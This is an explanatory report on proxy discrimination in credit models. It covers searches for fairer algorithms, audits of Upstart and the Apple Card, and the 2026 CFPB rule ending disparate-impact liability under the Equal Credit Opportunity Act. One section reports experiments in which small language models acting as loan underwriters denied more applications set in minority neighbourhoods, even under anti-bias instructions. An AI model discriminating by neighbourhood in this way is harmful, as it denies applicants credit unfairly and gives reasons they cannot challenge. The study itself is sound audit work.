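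A standard test would probably have missed Citibank's treatment of Armenian Americans for a similar reason. The census-based estimates that Chen and colleagues used covered Hispanic, white, Black and Asian or Pacific Islander residents. Most of the people Citibank refused would presumably have been counted as white, which would have put them in the comparison group.

### Testing one input at a time

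Once lenders find a gap, they traditionally look for the input responsible. In a method called "drop one out", they remove an input, rebuild the model and see how much the gap shrinks. They can then omit the input, cap it or replace it with something better.

Disparate impact testing works well enough when one input has an identifiable flaw. Gillis and colleagues cite an old example in which lenders measured applicants' gross income. This disadvantaged many elderly people, because less of their income was taxed and they kept more of it than others with the same gross income. Lenders could fix this by adjusting for tax.

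Dropping any one of the eleven weak fields raises the adverse impact ratio only from 0.33 to 0.36, so a tester who tried each field separately would conclude that it was nearly harmless. But dropping all eleven would eliminate the gap.

No lender could retrain its model to test every combination of inputs. The larger models in the FinRegLab experiment had 652 inputs, which make 212,226 possible pairs and about 2 × 10²³ possible sets of eleven. This is a good reason to change the whole model and measure the result instead of trying to attribute a disparity to particular inputs.

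### What counts as an alternative

Before searching for a less discriminatory model, a lender has to decide how well an alternative must perform, and the law is vague about this. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) finds that some courts in employment cases have required an "equally effective" alternative, while the federal employment agency has suggested that "comparably effective" is enough. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists working standards among financial institutions, including accepting a model within one or two percentage points of the original on a measure such as accuracy, or accepting any model that beats the institution's previous one.

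Practice differs widely, according to Upturn's summary of *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study that drew on 35 interviews with people who work on fair lending. In the study, one participant described searching the whole range of possible designs. Another said that many institutions mostly want "a credible performance" of a search to satisfy the regulator. Some firms would not accept any loss of model performance.

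That last policy protects the proxies that are most useful to the lender. In the example, removing the eleven fields raises the default rate among borrowers from 9 to 10 per cent. A lender that refuses to give up any performance will therefore keep the fields unless it finds better data to replace them, while one that tolerates a one-point rise in defaults can drop them. Upstart and the outside monitor that searched for alternatives to its model also disagreed about how much performance a lender should have to give up.

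### Searching by retraining

Less discriminatory alternatives to a model often exist because training is partly random. Two models trained on slightly different samples of the same data can be equally accurate but approve different people, and one may have a smaller gap in approval rates between groups.

Lenders sometimes object that a smaller gap must cost accuracy when the groups really do default at different rates. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when this is unavoidable. They score a model by the share of good borrowers it approves, minus the share of bad borrowers it approves, with a weight on the second share. A perfect model scores 1. If the weight is 1, the groups are of equal size and their default rates are 8 and 12 per cent, their formula gives a threshold of

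1 − (0.5 ÷ 0.9) × (0.92 − 0.88) = 0.978

Here 0.5 is group A's share of applicants, 0.9 is the share of all applicants who would repay, and 0.92 and 0.88 are the two groups' repayment rates. If a model scores below 0.978, some other set of decisions would serve the lender at least as well with no gap in approvals. No realistic credit model comes close to 0.978. But the proof assumes that the lender knows who will repay, so it does not guarantee that those decisions could be found using real inputs.

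Laufer and colleagues therefore also ran a simple search. They trained 100 versions of a model, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of data, and measured it on another. The results below compare the chosen model with the average version on a census dataset, where the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Model and source of variation | Change in gap | Change in performance score |
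|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled data | −4.5 points* | −1.1 points |
| Logistic regression, resampled data | −1.7 points* | −1.9 points* |
| Random forest, resampled data | −1.0 points* | +1.2 points* |
| Random forest, new random seed | −0.6 points* | +1.3 points* |

The gains were real but mostly small, and only the random forest improved on both measures. No reduction was significant on a dataset of German loans, which was much smaller and had little gap to begin with.

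*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers lenders a rule for when to stop searching for a fairer model. The lender sets a cost for training another model and a value for reducing the gap between groups, then stops when the expected benefit of one more model no longer covers its cost. The paper proves an upper limit on that benefit, which the lender could show to a court. On public credit and housing datasets, after about 60 models each new one improved the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point. This answers critics who complain that the search has no natural end because one more model might always be fairer. However, the result covers only repetitions of one training procedure, and a lender that used different inputs might do much better.

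### Searching for the smallest gap

Gillis and colleagues search more directly. They look for the linear formula with the smallest gap between groups, on condition that it makes no more errors of either kind than the lender's current model:

- the share of good borrowers it refuses must not rise
- the share of bad borrowers it approves must not rise

Their software can search every linear formula, so it can also prove when none meets the conditions. They measured the gap between groups as the difference in the share of good borrowers refused. They ran 18 searches on three public datasets, with two kinds of starting model and three sets of market conditions, and found a formula with a smaller gap every time. When the starting model was a random forest, they let each error rate rise by half a percentage point.

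One search used 10,459 credit records published by the scoring company FICO. It compared people who had little credit history with everyone else, and started from a logistic regression:

| | Original, search data | Alternative, search data | Original, new data | Alternative, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups | 13.9 points | 3.3 points | 10.2 points | 2.3 points |
| Good borrowers refused | 52.3% | 50.9% | 51.2% | 52.1% |
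| Bad borrowers approved | 9.6% | 8.6% | 11.6% | 12.6% |

On the data used for the search, the alternative was better in every respect. On new data it still closed more than three-quarters of the gap, but both error rates were about one percentage point higher than the original's. Many lenders would probably consider that a good trade.

### Whether the gains survive on new data

Gillis and colleagues report that the gap was smaller on new data in 15 of the 18 searches. But by their figures, the alternative was no worse than the original on either kind of error in only 2 of the 18, or 3 with the half-point tolerance. In one search on the German loans, the alternative approved 62 per cent of bad borrowers, compared with 34 per cent for the original. It also refused far fewer good borrowers, so it was a looser lending policy rather than a fairer version of the same one. Such results are not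 surprising with 1,000 loans split three ways. None of the searches compared racial groups.

Laufer and colleagues show why a court should not rely on past data alone. A rule could approve everyone who repaid in the lender's old records, along with every recent applicant. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and show no gap in approval rates between groups on the recent data, but it would be useless. They argue that an alternative should count only if one can reasonably expect it to do well in future, and that courts should be wary of a complicated model offered in place of a simple one.

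They also found that a careful search can reject models that later turn out to be fairer. With the resampled random forest, the version that looked best was the best of the 100 on new data only 37 per cent of the time. They therefore advise against punishing lenders merely for considering and rejecting a fairer model, since that would discourage them from searching.

The FinRegLab experiment is more encouraging on this point. Blattner and colleagues asked companies to propose fairer versions of credit card models, then tested these on a second dataset with a different mix of applicants. The automated searches had already done better than dropping inputs, and they still did well on the second dataset. FinRegLab's *Summary of Disparate Impact Usability Results* adds that they also beat reweighting the training data, though no automated method was always best and larger gains in fairness might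 reduce accuracy somewhat. The researchers had estimated which applicants belonged to a minority, so the gaps these searches closed were also estimates.

The gap can also shrink while the proxy remains. A search can keep the eleven fields and offset their effect on the gap, for instance by giving less weight to another input on which group B scores badly. The model would then still lower applicants' scores for resembling members of group B.

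### Using race to choose a model

Some of the most effective methods use data on race during training, which lenders worry could itself be disparate treatment. In joint optimisation, the training software minimises a combined target:

prediction error + weight × gap between groups

The lender can vary the weight to produce models with different trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. In adversarial debiasing, a second model predicts each applicant's group from the credit score, and training adjusts the credit model so that its scores reveal less about group membership. Both methods act on the whole score, so they can weaken a proxy without anyone identifying the inputs that make it up.

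FinRegLab reports that, without clearer guidance from regulators, lenders have hesitated to use techniques that consider race when choosing a formula. Defenders of these techniques usually reply that the finished model does not receive anyone's race, so two applicants with the same inputs get the same score. Sceptics answer that the formula would have been different if the groups had been different, and that some applicants are denied loans as a result.

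Lenders can keep race further from the training process. One method in the FinRegLab experiment tried many combinations of inputs and settings without using any data on race, then left a separate compliance team to compare the resulting models. The random retraining that Laufer and colleagues tested works similarly. But somebody still chooses the final model by looking at how each group fares. A court that objected to any use of race in choosing a model would also have to object to these methods, and to a lender that compared two finished models by their adverse impact ratios.

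## What outside audits of lenders and models have found

Lenders rarely publish tests of their own models, so much of the public evidence comes from outsiders, and what they can find depends on their access. Anyone can send a lender invented applications and see whether changing one detail changes the decision. An auditor needs the records of real applicants to learn how a model treats whole groups, and needs the model as well to look for a fairer version.

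### Testing Upstart from outside

Upstart's model sets the terms of loans made by its partner banks, using more than 1,500 inputs, some of them about education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center (SBPC), a non-profit group, published *Educational Redlining*, which accused Upstart of charging people more because of where they had studied. According to KPBS (2020), a public broadcaster, the group had applied online as a 24-year-old man in New York who earned $50,000 a year as a financial analyst, changing only his college between applications.

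The SBPC published loan prices for graduates of three colleges. On a $30,000 loan, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University. A graduate of New Mexico State University, which has many Hispanic students, would have paid $1,724 more than the NYU graduate. An SBPC lawyer told the broadcaster WSHU (2020) that the group could find no explanation for the differences other than the college.

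Upstart disputed this. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the first of four reports by the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, summarises Upstart's reply without taking sides. The SBPC had collected 26 quotes over two and a half months, all based on one real person's credit report. Upstart said that changes to its model and to the credit report during that time accounted for about half of the price differences, and that the Howard graduate had received a better rate than roughly half of the 26 applicants. The SBPC answered that any relevant change in the credit score fell outside the period it had used.

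Even if Upstart was right about the changes, the Howard graduate would still have paid about $1,750 more. The SBPC could have settled this by requesting quotes for each college on the same day and repeating the test. The test is good evidence that the college affected the price, but it used one invented borrower and a few colleges, so it can't establish how Black or Hispanic graduates fared in general.

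Upstart itself provided the explanation after a group of senators wrote to ask about its use of education data. It sorted about 2,700 colleges into eight groups, mainly by the average test scores of their incoming students, and its model used the group as an input. More than 95 per cent of historically Black colleges were in the bottom half. In a review published by Senator Warren's office, Senate Democrats presumed that Howard's lower average test scores had caused the price gap.

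Denial reasons could not have exposed any of this, because the invented applicants received offers. A lender must give reasons for refusing a loan, but not for the price of a loan it offers. A rejected applicant might have seen a reason about their college if it had been among the few inputs, out of 1,500, that most affected the decision, but they would not have learned that Upstart ranked colleges by test scores.

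### What changed before the monitor arrived

Upstart stopped using test scores in 2020 and grouped colleges by their graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80 per cent of students belong to one minority group. If graduates of those colleges earn $40,000 on average and other graduates earn $50,000, one of them whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10 per cent above its group's average. Upstart treats it like a college outside the group whose graduates earn $55,000.

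The adjustment resembles Pope and Sydnor's remedy, since it removes the average difference between two groups of colleges and keeps the differences within each. But it leaves out many colleges with large minority enrolments. Under federal law, a college is Hispanic-serving if at least 25 per cent of its students are Hispanic, and Upstart said such low thresholds would have included too many colleges.

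In December 2020 Upstart, the SBPC and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax and its statistical consultants tested the model after these changes, so they did not establish whether the old grouping by test scores had been a proxy for race, or whether replacing it had helped.

### Looking for proxies inside Upstart's model

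The monitor defined a close proxy as an input whose predictive value comes solely or largely from its correlation with a protected characteristic. This is stricter than Prince and Schwarcz's condition, which requires only part of the value to come from that correlation. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of the effect of house moves was due to national origin, so they would be a borderline case under the monitor's definition.

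Relman Colfax's second report (2021) describes a two-stage test. The first stage checks whether the model's inputs can predict a person's race or national origin, which the firm estimated from surnames and addresses. The second stage retrains the credit model with and without any suspicious inputs, first on white applicants alone and then on everyone else, to see whether those inputs still improve predictions within each group.

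For race, the firm never reached the second stage. It measured predictions with the F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of group members found, and equals 1 for perfect predictions. Random guesses in proportion to the groups' sizes scored 0.434. Using all of Upstart's inputs, a logistic regression scored 0.495 and a random forest scored 0.480. No single input predicted race notably well either.

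The firm measured single inputs by their Information Value and looked more closely only at those scoring above 0.3. Each of the eleven weak fields in the earlier example would score about 0.16. But the models that used all the inputs together should have detected such fields, so those models' low scores are evidence against a strong emergent proxy for race at Upstart.

These results do not rule out an emergent proxy. Errors in the estimates of race would have lowered the scores, and an average can hide a combination of inputs that picks out a small group, such as recent immigrants. The monitor warned that its method could not show whether combinations formed inside the model were acting as proxies. In a further check, it condensed overlapping inputs into separate components and had to remove about 200 components before the remaining ability to predict race disappeared. The data's limited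 ability to predict race was evidently spread over many inputs, as it would be in an emergent proxy.

The results for age were different. In Relman Colfax's third report (2022), guessing whether an applicant was at least 62 scored 0.062, while a model with Upstart's inputs scored 0.557. One of the inputs that revealed age was the year of the applicant's most recent degree. In the second stage, removing the revealing inputs made predictions slightly but significantly worse within at least one age group. The monitor concluded that the inputs were not solely proxies for age. The small effect supports that conclusion, but it is weaker evidence that the inputs' value did not come *largely* from age.

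Upstart already capped some time-related inputs, so the model treats all values beyond a certain length of time the same. The monitor recommended a tighter cap for unusual inputs such as the degree year, and Upstart agreed.

### The approval gap and the alternatives

The monitor found an adverse impact ratio below 0.90, its threshold for concern, for Black applicants in early 2021 and again in early 2022. The ratios for women and, by 2022, for Hispanic applicants were also unfavourable but above 0.90. The public reports omit the exact figures. The monitor did not control for creditworthiness, because doing so can hide a gap that a better model would avoid. It said such a gap was not unusual in credit models and did not by itself prove a violation.

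Upstart's monitor found higher interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but the differences were too small to meet its test of practical significance. Because of that threshold, Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) says that the monitor found no pricing disparities.

The monitor then searched for models with a smaller approval gap, by trying different combinations of inputs and training settings. Two of the results illustrate the choice:

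| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error, in points | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Adverse impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher (figure withheld) | At least 0.90 |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The error measure covered early repayment as well as default, since both reduce what investors earn. Model 2 did as well as Upstart's model at predicting default alone. The profit figures are based on the assumption that Upstart's model predicts every borrower's risk correctly, which the monitor knew was untrue.

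### How much accuracy a lender must give up

The monitor proposed accepting any alternative model whose error was within 10 points of the existing model's. It chose that figure because the existing model's average error would vary by about that much from one sample of borrowers to another. Model 2 qualified and Model 4 did not.

Upstart objected that the two models should be compared directly on the same samples. If its model had errors of 490, 500 and 510 points on three samples, and an alternative had errors of 495, 505 and 515, the ranges would overlap even though the alternative was worse on every sample. Upstart also argued that its business depends on the most accurate predictions possible, because the banks and investors that supply the money are sensitive to errors.

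Upstart's method is the better way to tell whether one model is less accurate than another. The monitor replied that a reliable difference can still be too small to matter, and tested this by training two models on older loans. The fairer model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This only weakly supports the monitor's view, because the monitor chose which inputs to remove using data that included the later loans.

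According to Relman Colfax's final report (2024), the monitor and Upstart never agreed. The monitor warned that a lender that insists a fairer model perform equally well may "rarely if ever" adopt one, however elaborate its testing. It also accepted that a court might side with Upstart. Nobody tried Model 2 on real applicants, because Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was finished.

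Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. It planned to use its newest search method mainly for ratios below 0.80, citing the cost. In a statement reported in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, the company called lower approval rates for Black applicants "an industry-wide challenge" and attributed them to decades of racial inequity.

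No one could have reached the main findings from Upstart's denial notices alone. The approval gap appears only when groups are compared, and the monitor had to train new models to learn that a smaller gap was possible. The monitor found no sign of a single strong proxy for race, which is what the notices would have been most useful for exposing.

### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs, was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain why. A co-founder of Apple described a similar difference between his limit and his wife's. Many people suspected that Goldman Sachs's algorithm discriminated against women.

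The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). It interviewed customers who had complained, read several thousand pages of records from Apple and the issuing bank, and ran a regression analysis on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the department found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact.

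It also asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the regulator. The bank cited factors such as credit score, income, existing debts and missed payments. Couples who shared their finances often had different credit records, for instance because only one partner was named on the mortgage.

This is good evidence that the bank did not treat applicants worse simply for being women. It is weaker evidence about proxies, because some of the credit characteristics the regulator held equal, such as having a mortgage in one's own name, could themselves be proxies for sex. The report does not list those characteristics, give the size of any difference, or describe a search for alternative models. It does acknowledge that lawful credit scores can reflect past discrimination.

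The regulator was more critical of how the bank dealt with customers. The law required the bank to explain refusals but not low credit limits, so the entrepreneur's wife had no right to an explanation of hers. Customers also had to wait six months before they could appeal. The bank dropped that rule soon after the complaints, and Apple later described on its website the data used in credit decisions. A new programme told some rejected applicants how to qualify. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by March 2021, and nearly 5,000 had been approved for a card.

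Better explanations might have prevented the controversy, but they would not have settled whether the bank discriminated. The bank's reasons showed why one spouse's limit was lower than the other's. A model that discriminated by proxy could have produced the same ordinary-sounding reasons, so the regulator needed data on other applicants to reach a conclusion.

### Language models as underwriters

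Researchers can audit a language model without a lender's permission. They can give it as many versions of an application as they like, changing one detail at a time. The studies below use this method, and none tested a system that a lender was using.

In early experiments, researchers told the model each applicant's race. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, describe one in which Bowen and co-authors built 6,000 applications from 1,000 real mortgage records, varied the applicant's race and credit score, and found racial disparities in the decisions of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. In another, Cook and Kazinnik found larger racial gaps than those in historical lending. Such tests show how a stated race affects a model's decisions, but not whether the model uses a proxy for race. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a less direct test, in which applications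 carry names associated with Black or white people. It measures the model's confidence as well as its decision, which could reveal a bias too slight to change many outcomes.

Agarwal and colleagues tested neighbourhood as a proxy. They took real mortgage applications that lenders had refused in 2023, from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They made a second version of each, set in a mostly white area with a similar average income in the same metropolitan region. The applicant's own income, debts and loan stayed the same. The prompt gave the area's relative income and its percentage of minority residents.

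This produced 8,373 pairs, which the researchers gave to four small open models. Each model had to approve or deny the loan and, if it denied it, choose from the nine standard reasons that mortgage lenders report to the government. The researchers analysed five states and three minority groups separately, which made 15 comparisons per model:

| Model | Comparisons with significantly more denials in minority areas | Comparisons with significantly more reasons per denial in minority areas |
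|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 14 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 13 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 12 |

The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7 per cent of applications, compared with 34.0 per cent of the same applications set in white areas. The second column covers only pairs in which the model denied both versions, and the differences there were often small. In the New York comparison, Llama-3.1-8B gave an average of 2.46 reasons for Hispanic areas and 2.27 for white ones.

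The researchers also tried adding instructions to the prompt. One asked for fair decisions that complied with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Another said the neighbourhood must not influence the decision or the reasons. A third cast the model as a compliance examiner and called any such influence illegal proxy discrimination. None reliably removed the disparities, which grew in some cases. A lender would do better to leave the neighbourhood figures out of the prompt, although a model might still infer them from an address.

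These results may not apply to current systems. Three of the four models date from 2024, the fourth is a later adaptation of one of them, and all are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. Real lenders had refused all the applications, so the denial rates do not represent ordinary applicants. The two areas' incomes, as a percentage of the regional average, could also differ by up to 10 points, which might explain a little of the gap. The proxy tested, a figure for the minority share of the population, was also more obvious than most.

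Even so, nobody could have found this proxy by reading one denial on its own. None of the nine standard reasons mentions the neighbourhood, so a model that refused a loan on that basis could only choose "other" or give an inaccurate reason. The instructions against bias widened the gap between areas in how often the models chose "other", a reason that gives applicants nothing to correct or challenge.

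Comparing thousands of reasons was more informative. Mistral-7B approved almost the same share of applications in both kinds of area, so an audit of its decisions alone would have found very little. But it gave more reasons for denials in minority areas. The reasons exposed the neighbourhood's influence only because the researchers had two versions of every application and knew exactly how they differed.

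The reasons real lenders give can also show patterns across many denials. Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis of confidential mortgage records from 2018 to 2021, in which lenders gave "other" as a reason more often to applicants of colour than to comparable white applicants, and insufficient collateral less often. An examiner who sees this pattern has grounds to ask what "other" means, though the pattern alone does not identify a proxy. The comparison is possible because mortgage lenders report their decisions and applicants' race to the government. The parties to the Upstart monitorship recommended similar public reporting for personal loans, car loans, credit cards and student loans.

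## Whether a proxy that nobody intended is still unlawful

Until July 2026, a lender could break the Equal Credit Opportunity Act without meaning to. Regulation B included an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. A model that had formed a proxy in training could fail this test even if nobody at the lender knew about the proxy.

The CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B in a rule published on 22 April 2026 that took effect on 21 July. The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for the test. Under the new official comment 6(a)-2, the Act prohibits a neutral practice only if it uses criteria that function as proxies for protected characteristics and are "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on the basis of those characteristics. The ban on disparate treatment and the duty to give reasons remain.

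### What counts as intent

A lender can discriminate intentionally without being hostile to a protected group. The Justice Department's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), an opinion written for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), concludes that a protected characteristic must be a "conscious factor" in the lender's decision. It adds in a footnote that lenders discriminate intentionally if they choose a neutral trait because they believe it correlates with a protected one. Its example, from a Supreme Court case, is an employer who targets workers with a particular pension status, assuming they are likely to be older.

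Citibank's reviewers would fail this test. They looked for certain surname endings because they took them as signs of Armenian origin, and their worry about fraud would not help the bank.

But a lender can deliberately choose an input without intending it as a proxy. Amoco chose to score ZIP codes, for example, but under the 2026 rule Cherry would have to show that Amoco used them because of the race of their residents. Evidence that the practice disadvantaged Black applicants more might support that claim, but would not by itself make the practice unlawful.

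An emergent proxy fits the rule's exception even less well. Nobody had group membership in mind when the model learned to use the eleven weak fields, so the federal credit law, as the CFPB reads it, allows their use.

The Justice Department reasoned that a decision made without taking account of a protected characteristic would have been the same if that characteristic had been different. That holds for a single applicant whose eleven fields stay the same. But it also holds for a deliberate proxy, since Citibank's reviewers would presumably have refused a non-Armenian who had taken an Armenian surname by marriage. It does not hold for the model as a whole, because training would have given the fields no weight if the two groups had defaulted at the same rate. Group membership therefore helped cause the refusals through the training data, although no person was considering it.

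Many commenters on the proposed rule warned that intentional discrimination is hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The CFPB replied that neutral policies would still be unlawful if they were proxies or pretexts for discrimination. It also said that disparate impact liability could discourage lenders from using AI to expand access to credit, and that if neutral practices with unequal effects were now lawful, that was Congress's choice.

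### A proxy the lender finds and keeps

Suppose the lender tests the eleven fields together and learns that they predict default only by identifying members of group B. It keeps them because dropping them would increase its losses. Nobody designed this proxy, but the rule also covers criteria that a lender *applies* with the forbidden intention. It is unclear whether knowing about the proxy is enough to show that intention.

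The Supreme Court considered a similar question in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), about a state law that gave military veterans priority for government jobs. Legislators must have known that the law would mostly benefit men. The Court upheld it because the legislators had passed it "in spite of" its effect on women, not "because of" that effect. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* cites the case as a guide to finding the purpose behind a neutral policy. The lender could likewise argue that it kept the fields to reduce its losses, in spite of the harm to group B.

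That defence is more convincing for some proxies than for others. In the earlier example of house moves, part of the effect remained after accounting for national origin, so the lender has a reason to count moves besides their correlation with being an immigrant. The eleven fields, however, reduce the lender's losses only by picking out group B, so a lender that knows this and keeps them is relying on their correlation with group B. That is very close to the conduct described in the Justice Department's footnote, and a court could reasonably call it intentional.

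A plaintiff might also cite the CFPB's reading of the Act's punitive damages provision. Courts setting those damages must consider how far a lender's violation was intentional, and critics of the rule argued that this implies some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answered that the provision might refer to different degrees of intent, and that even reckless disregard for the law is a form of intentional behaviour. It cited a dictionary that defines disregard as "conscious indifference to the consequences of an act". A lender that finds a proxy and does nothing about it fits that definition fairly well, although the CFPB was not discussing proxies there.

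Some lenders asked the CFPB to declare that statistical gaps alone cannot prove intent to discriminate, but the CFPB left the question to the courts. The Justice Department accepts that unequal effects can sometimes suggest intentional discrimination.

An adverse action notice would add little to this evidence, because the rule depends on what the lender meant to do. A lender that has printed "length of residence" in thousands of notices can hardly deny knowing that its model uses that input, but it may not know that the input predicts default by picking out immigrants.

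### The argument over the Act's wording

The CFPB based its rule mainly on the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions, not just to the mindset of those who take them, and if this reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act forbids people to refuse to sell or rent a home, or "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race. Employment law has a similar phrase, "otherwise adversely affect". The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has neither phrase and forbids lenders to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of a protected characteristic.

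The CFPB also drew support from exceptions in each law. The credit law allows some practices that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as using age in a statistically sound scoring system. The Fair Housing Act has an exception that lets property appraisers consider factors other than race and the other protected characteristics. That exception would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination.

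Critics pointed to a different clause of the Fair Housing Act, section 805(a), which covers home loans. Its wording is much like the credit law's and has no phrase about consequences, yet the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB replied that the Court had barely explained this part of its decision, and that the appraisers' exception is in the same section. The reply is partly persuasive, but accepting it means reading similar words in two lending laws differently.

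The critics' other main argument draws on the law's history. The Senate committee that hoped notices would deter discrimination also wrote in the same 1976 report that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The Federal Reserve, which then administered Regulation B, adopted the effects test in 1977 based on this history. One consumer group noted that Congress had rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the law to intentional discrimination.

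The CFPB answered that committee reports are not law and cannot add what the text leaves out. Supporters of the rule added that the 1976 reports came two years after Congress wrote the basic ban. The courts had not settled the question. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts had found that the Act covers disparate impact and two had assumed it does without deciding, but none had analysed the wording closely.

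In 2018, the Justice Department advised the CFPB that one could reasonably read the Act to cover disparate impact. At that time, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts have had to find the best reading themselves, and the department now thinks the best reading excludes disparate impact. The Supreme Court's present emphasis on text probably favours the CFPB, but a court could still conclude from section 805(a) and the long history of the effects test that the Act covers disparate impact.

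The CFPB also worried that disparate impact liability raises a constitutional problem by pushing lenders to balance their results by race. Critics objected that the proposal gave no example of a lender doing this, and that approving one borrower does not generally mean refusing another. Training a model to narrow the gap between groups, as some companies in the FinRegLab experiment did, is at least close to the balancing that worried the CFPB. Simply removing a proxy is different, because the lender then relies less on group membership.

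### The lawsuits against the rule

Two groups of plaintiffs have sued to overturn the rule. Two non-profits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, filed the first suit with the companies BLDS and SolasAI on 27 May 2026 in the federal court in Washington, D.C. BLDS provides statistical analysis to clients such as banks, and SolasAI develops software, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). SolasAI also took part in the FinRegLab project. Both companies presumably stand to lose business if lenders do less testing.

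These plaintiffs argue that the rule is arbitrary, conflicts with the Act and exceeds the CFPB's authority, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). They also say it is invalid because of how the agency's acting director was appointed. American Banker's *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports their complaint that the CFPB finished the rule in 32 days and acknowledged that it would probably increase discrimination. Elena Babinecz, who used to manage the CFPB's rulemaking under the Act, told the newspaper that the agency had needed more time to consider the 64,518 comments it received, but she expected the lawsuit to be hard to win. The CFPB says the number and detail of the comments show that people had enough time to respond.

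The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit on 29 October 2026 in the federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, explains that they are challenging the rule's three main changes: ending disparate impact liability, narrowing the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and restricting lending programmes meant for disadvantaged groups.

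Applicants who are refused credit can challenge the CFPB's reading without waiting for either case to finish. They can still sue under the Act and argue that it covers disparate impact, because the courts ultimately decide what it means. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, is one of the two appeals courts that had accepted such claims.

### Mortgages and state law

Federal agencies are unlikely to bring a case over an unintended proxy. The FTC announced on 7 August 2026 that it would no longer pursue disparate impact claims, though it will still bring disparate treatment cases. Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* reports that the agency also loosened three earlier settlements.

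Mortgages are different, because the Fair Housing Act also applies to them and the 2015 Supreme Court decision still stands. An unintended proxy for race can therefore be unlawful in a mortgage model even if it is lawful in a credit card model, as it is at least under the CFPB's reading of the credit law. But the Fair Housing Act does not list age or marital status, so it would not cover an unintended proxy for either. Federal enforcement has weakened here too. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* includes the Department of Housing and Urban Development among the agencies that have rejected or stepped back from disparate impact.

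For credit cards, car loans and student loans, much now depends on the states. Massachusetts alleged disparate impact in its 2025 settlement with Earnest. New Jersey has had detailed disparate impact rules since late 2025. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance on lending and other subjects on 17 September 2026, saying they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections.

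The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate-impact rules, which its lawyers called "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation" (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). The association argues that the state is pushing lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The CFPB's new comment may help that argument, because it forbids lenders from adopting neutral criteria to *advantage* people on the basis of a protected characteristic, as well as to disadvantage them.

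### Why lenders welcomed the rule

Trade groups and other supporters told the CFPB that the rule would give lenders clearer obligations and more freedom to offer new products. Some complained that examiners had measured disparate impact inconsistently, or had used it to press mortgage companies to open branches in particular places. Testing is also expensive. The Justice Department cited a declaration from an earlier lawsuit against the CFPB, which said that a single regulator's decision to read disparate impact into a law could cost one company more than $1 million a year.

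One industry commenter argued that lenders have every incentive to find policies that needlessly keep them from making good loans. The argument is sound when an input predicts badly, as gross income does for elderly applicants. But removing the eleven fields would cost the lender money, so a lender that thinks only of profit has no reason to look for proxies like these.

### Who still has to test

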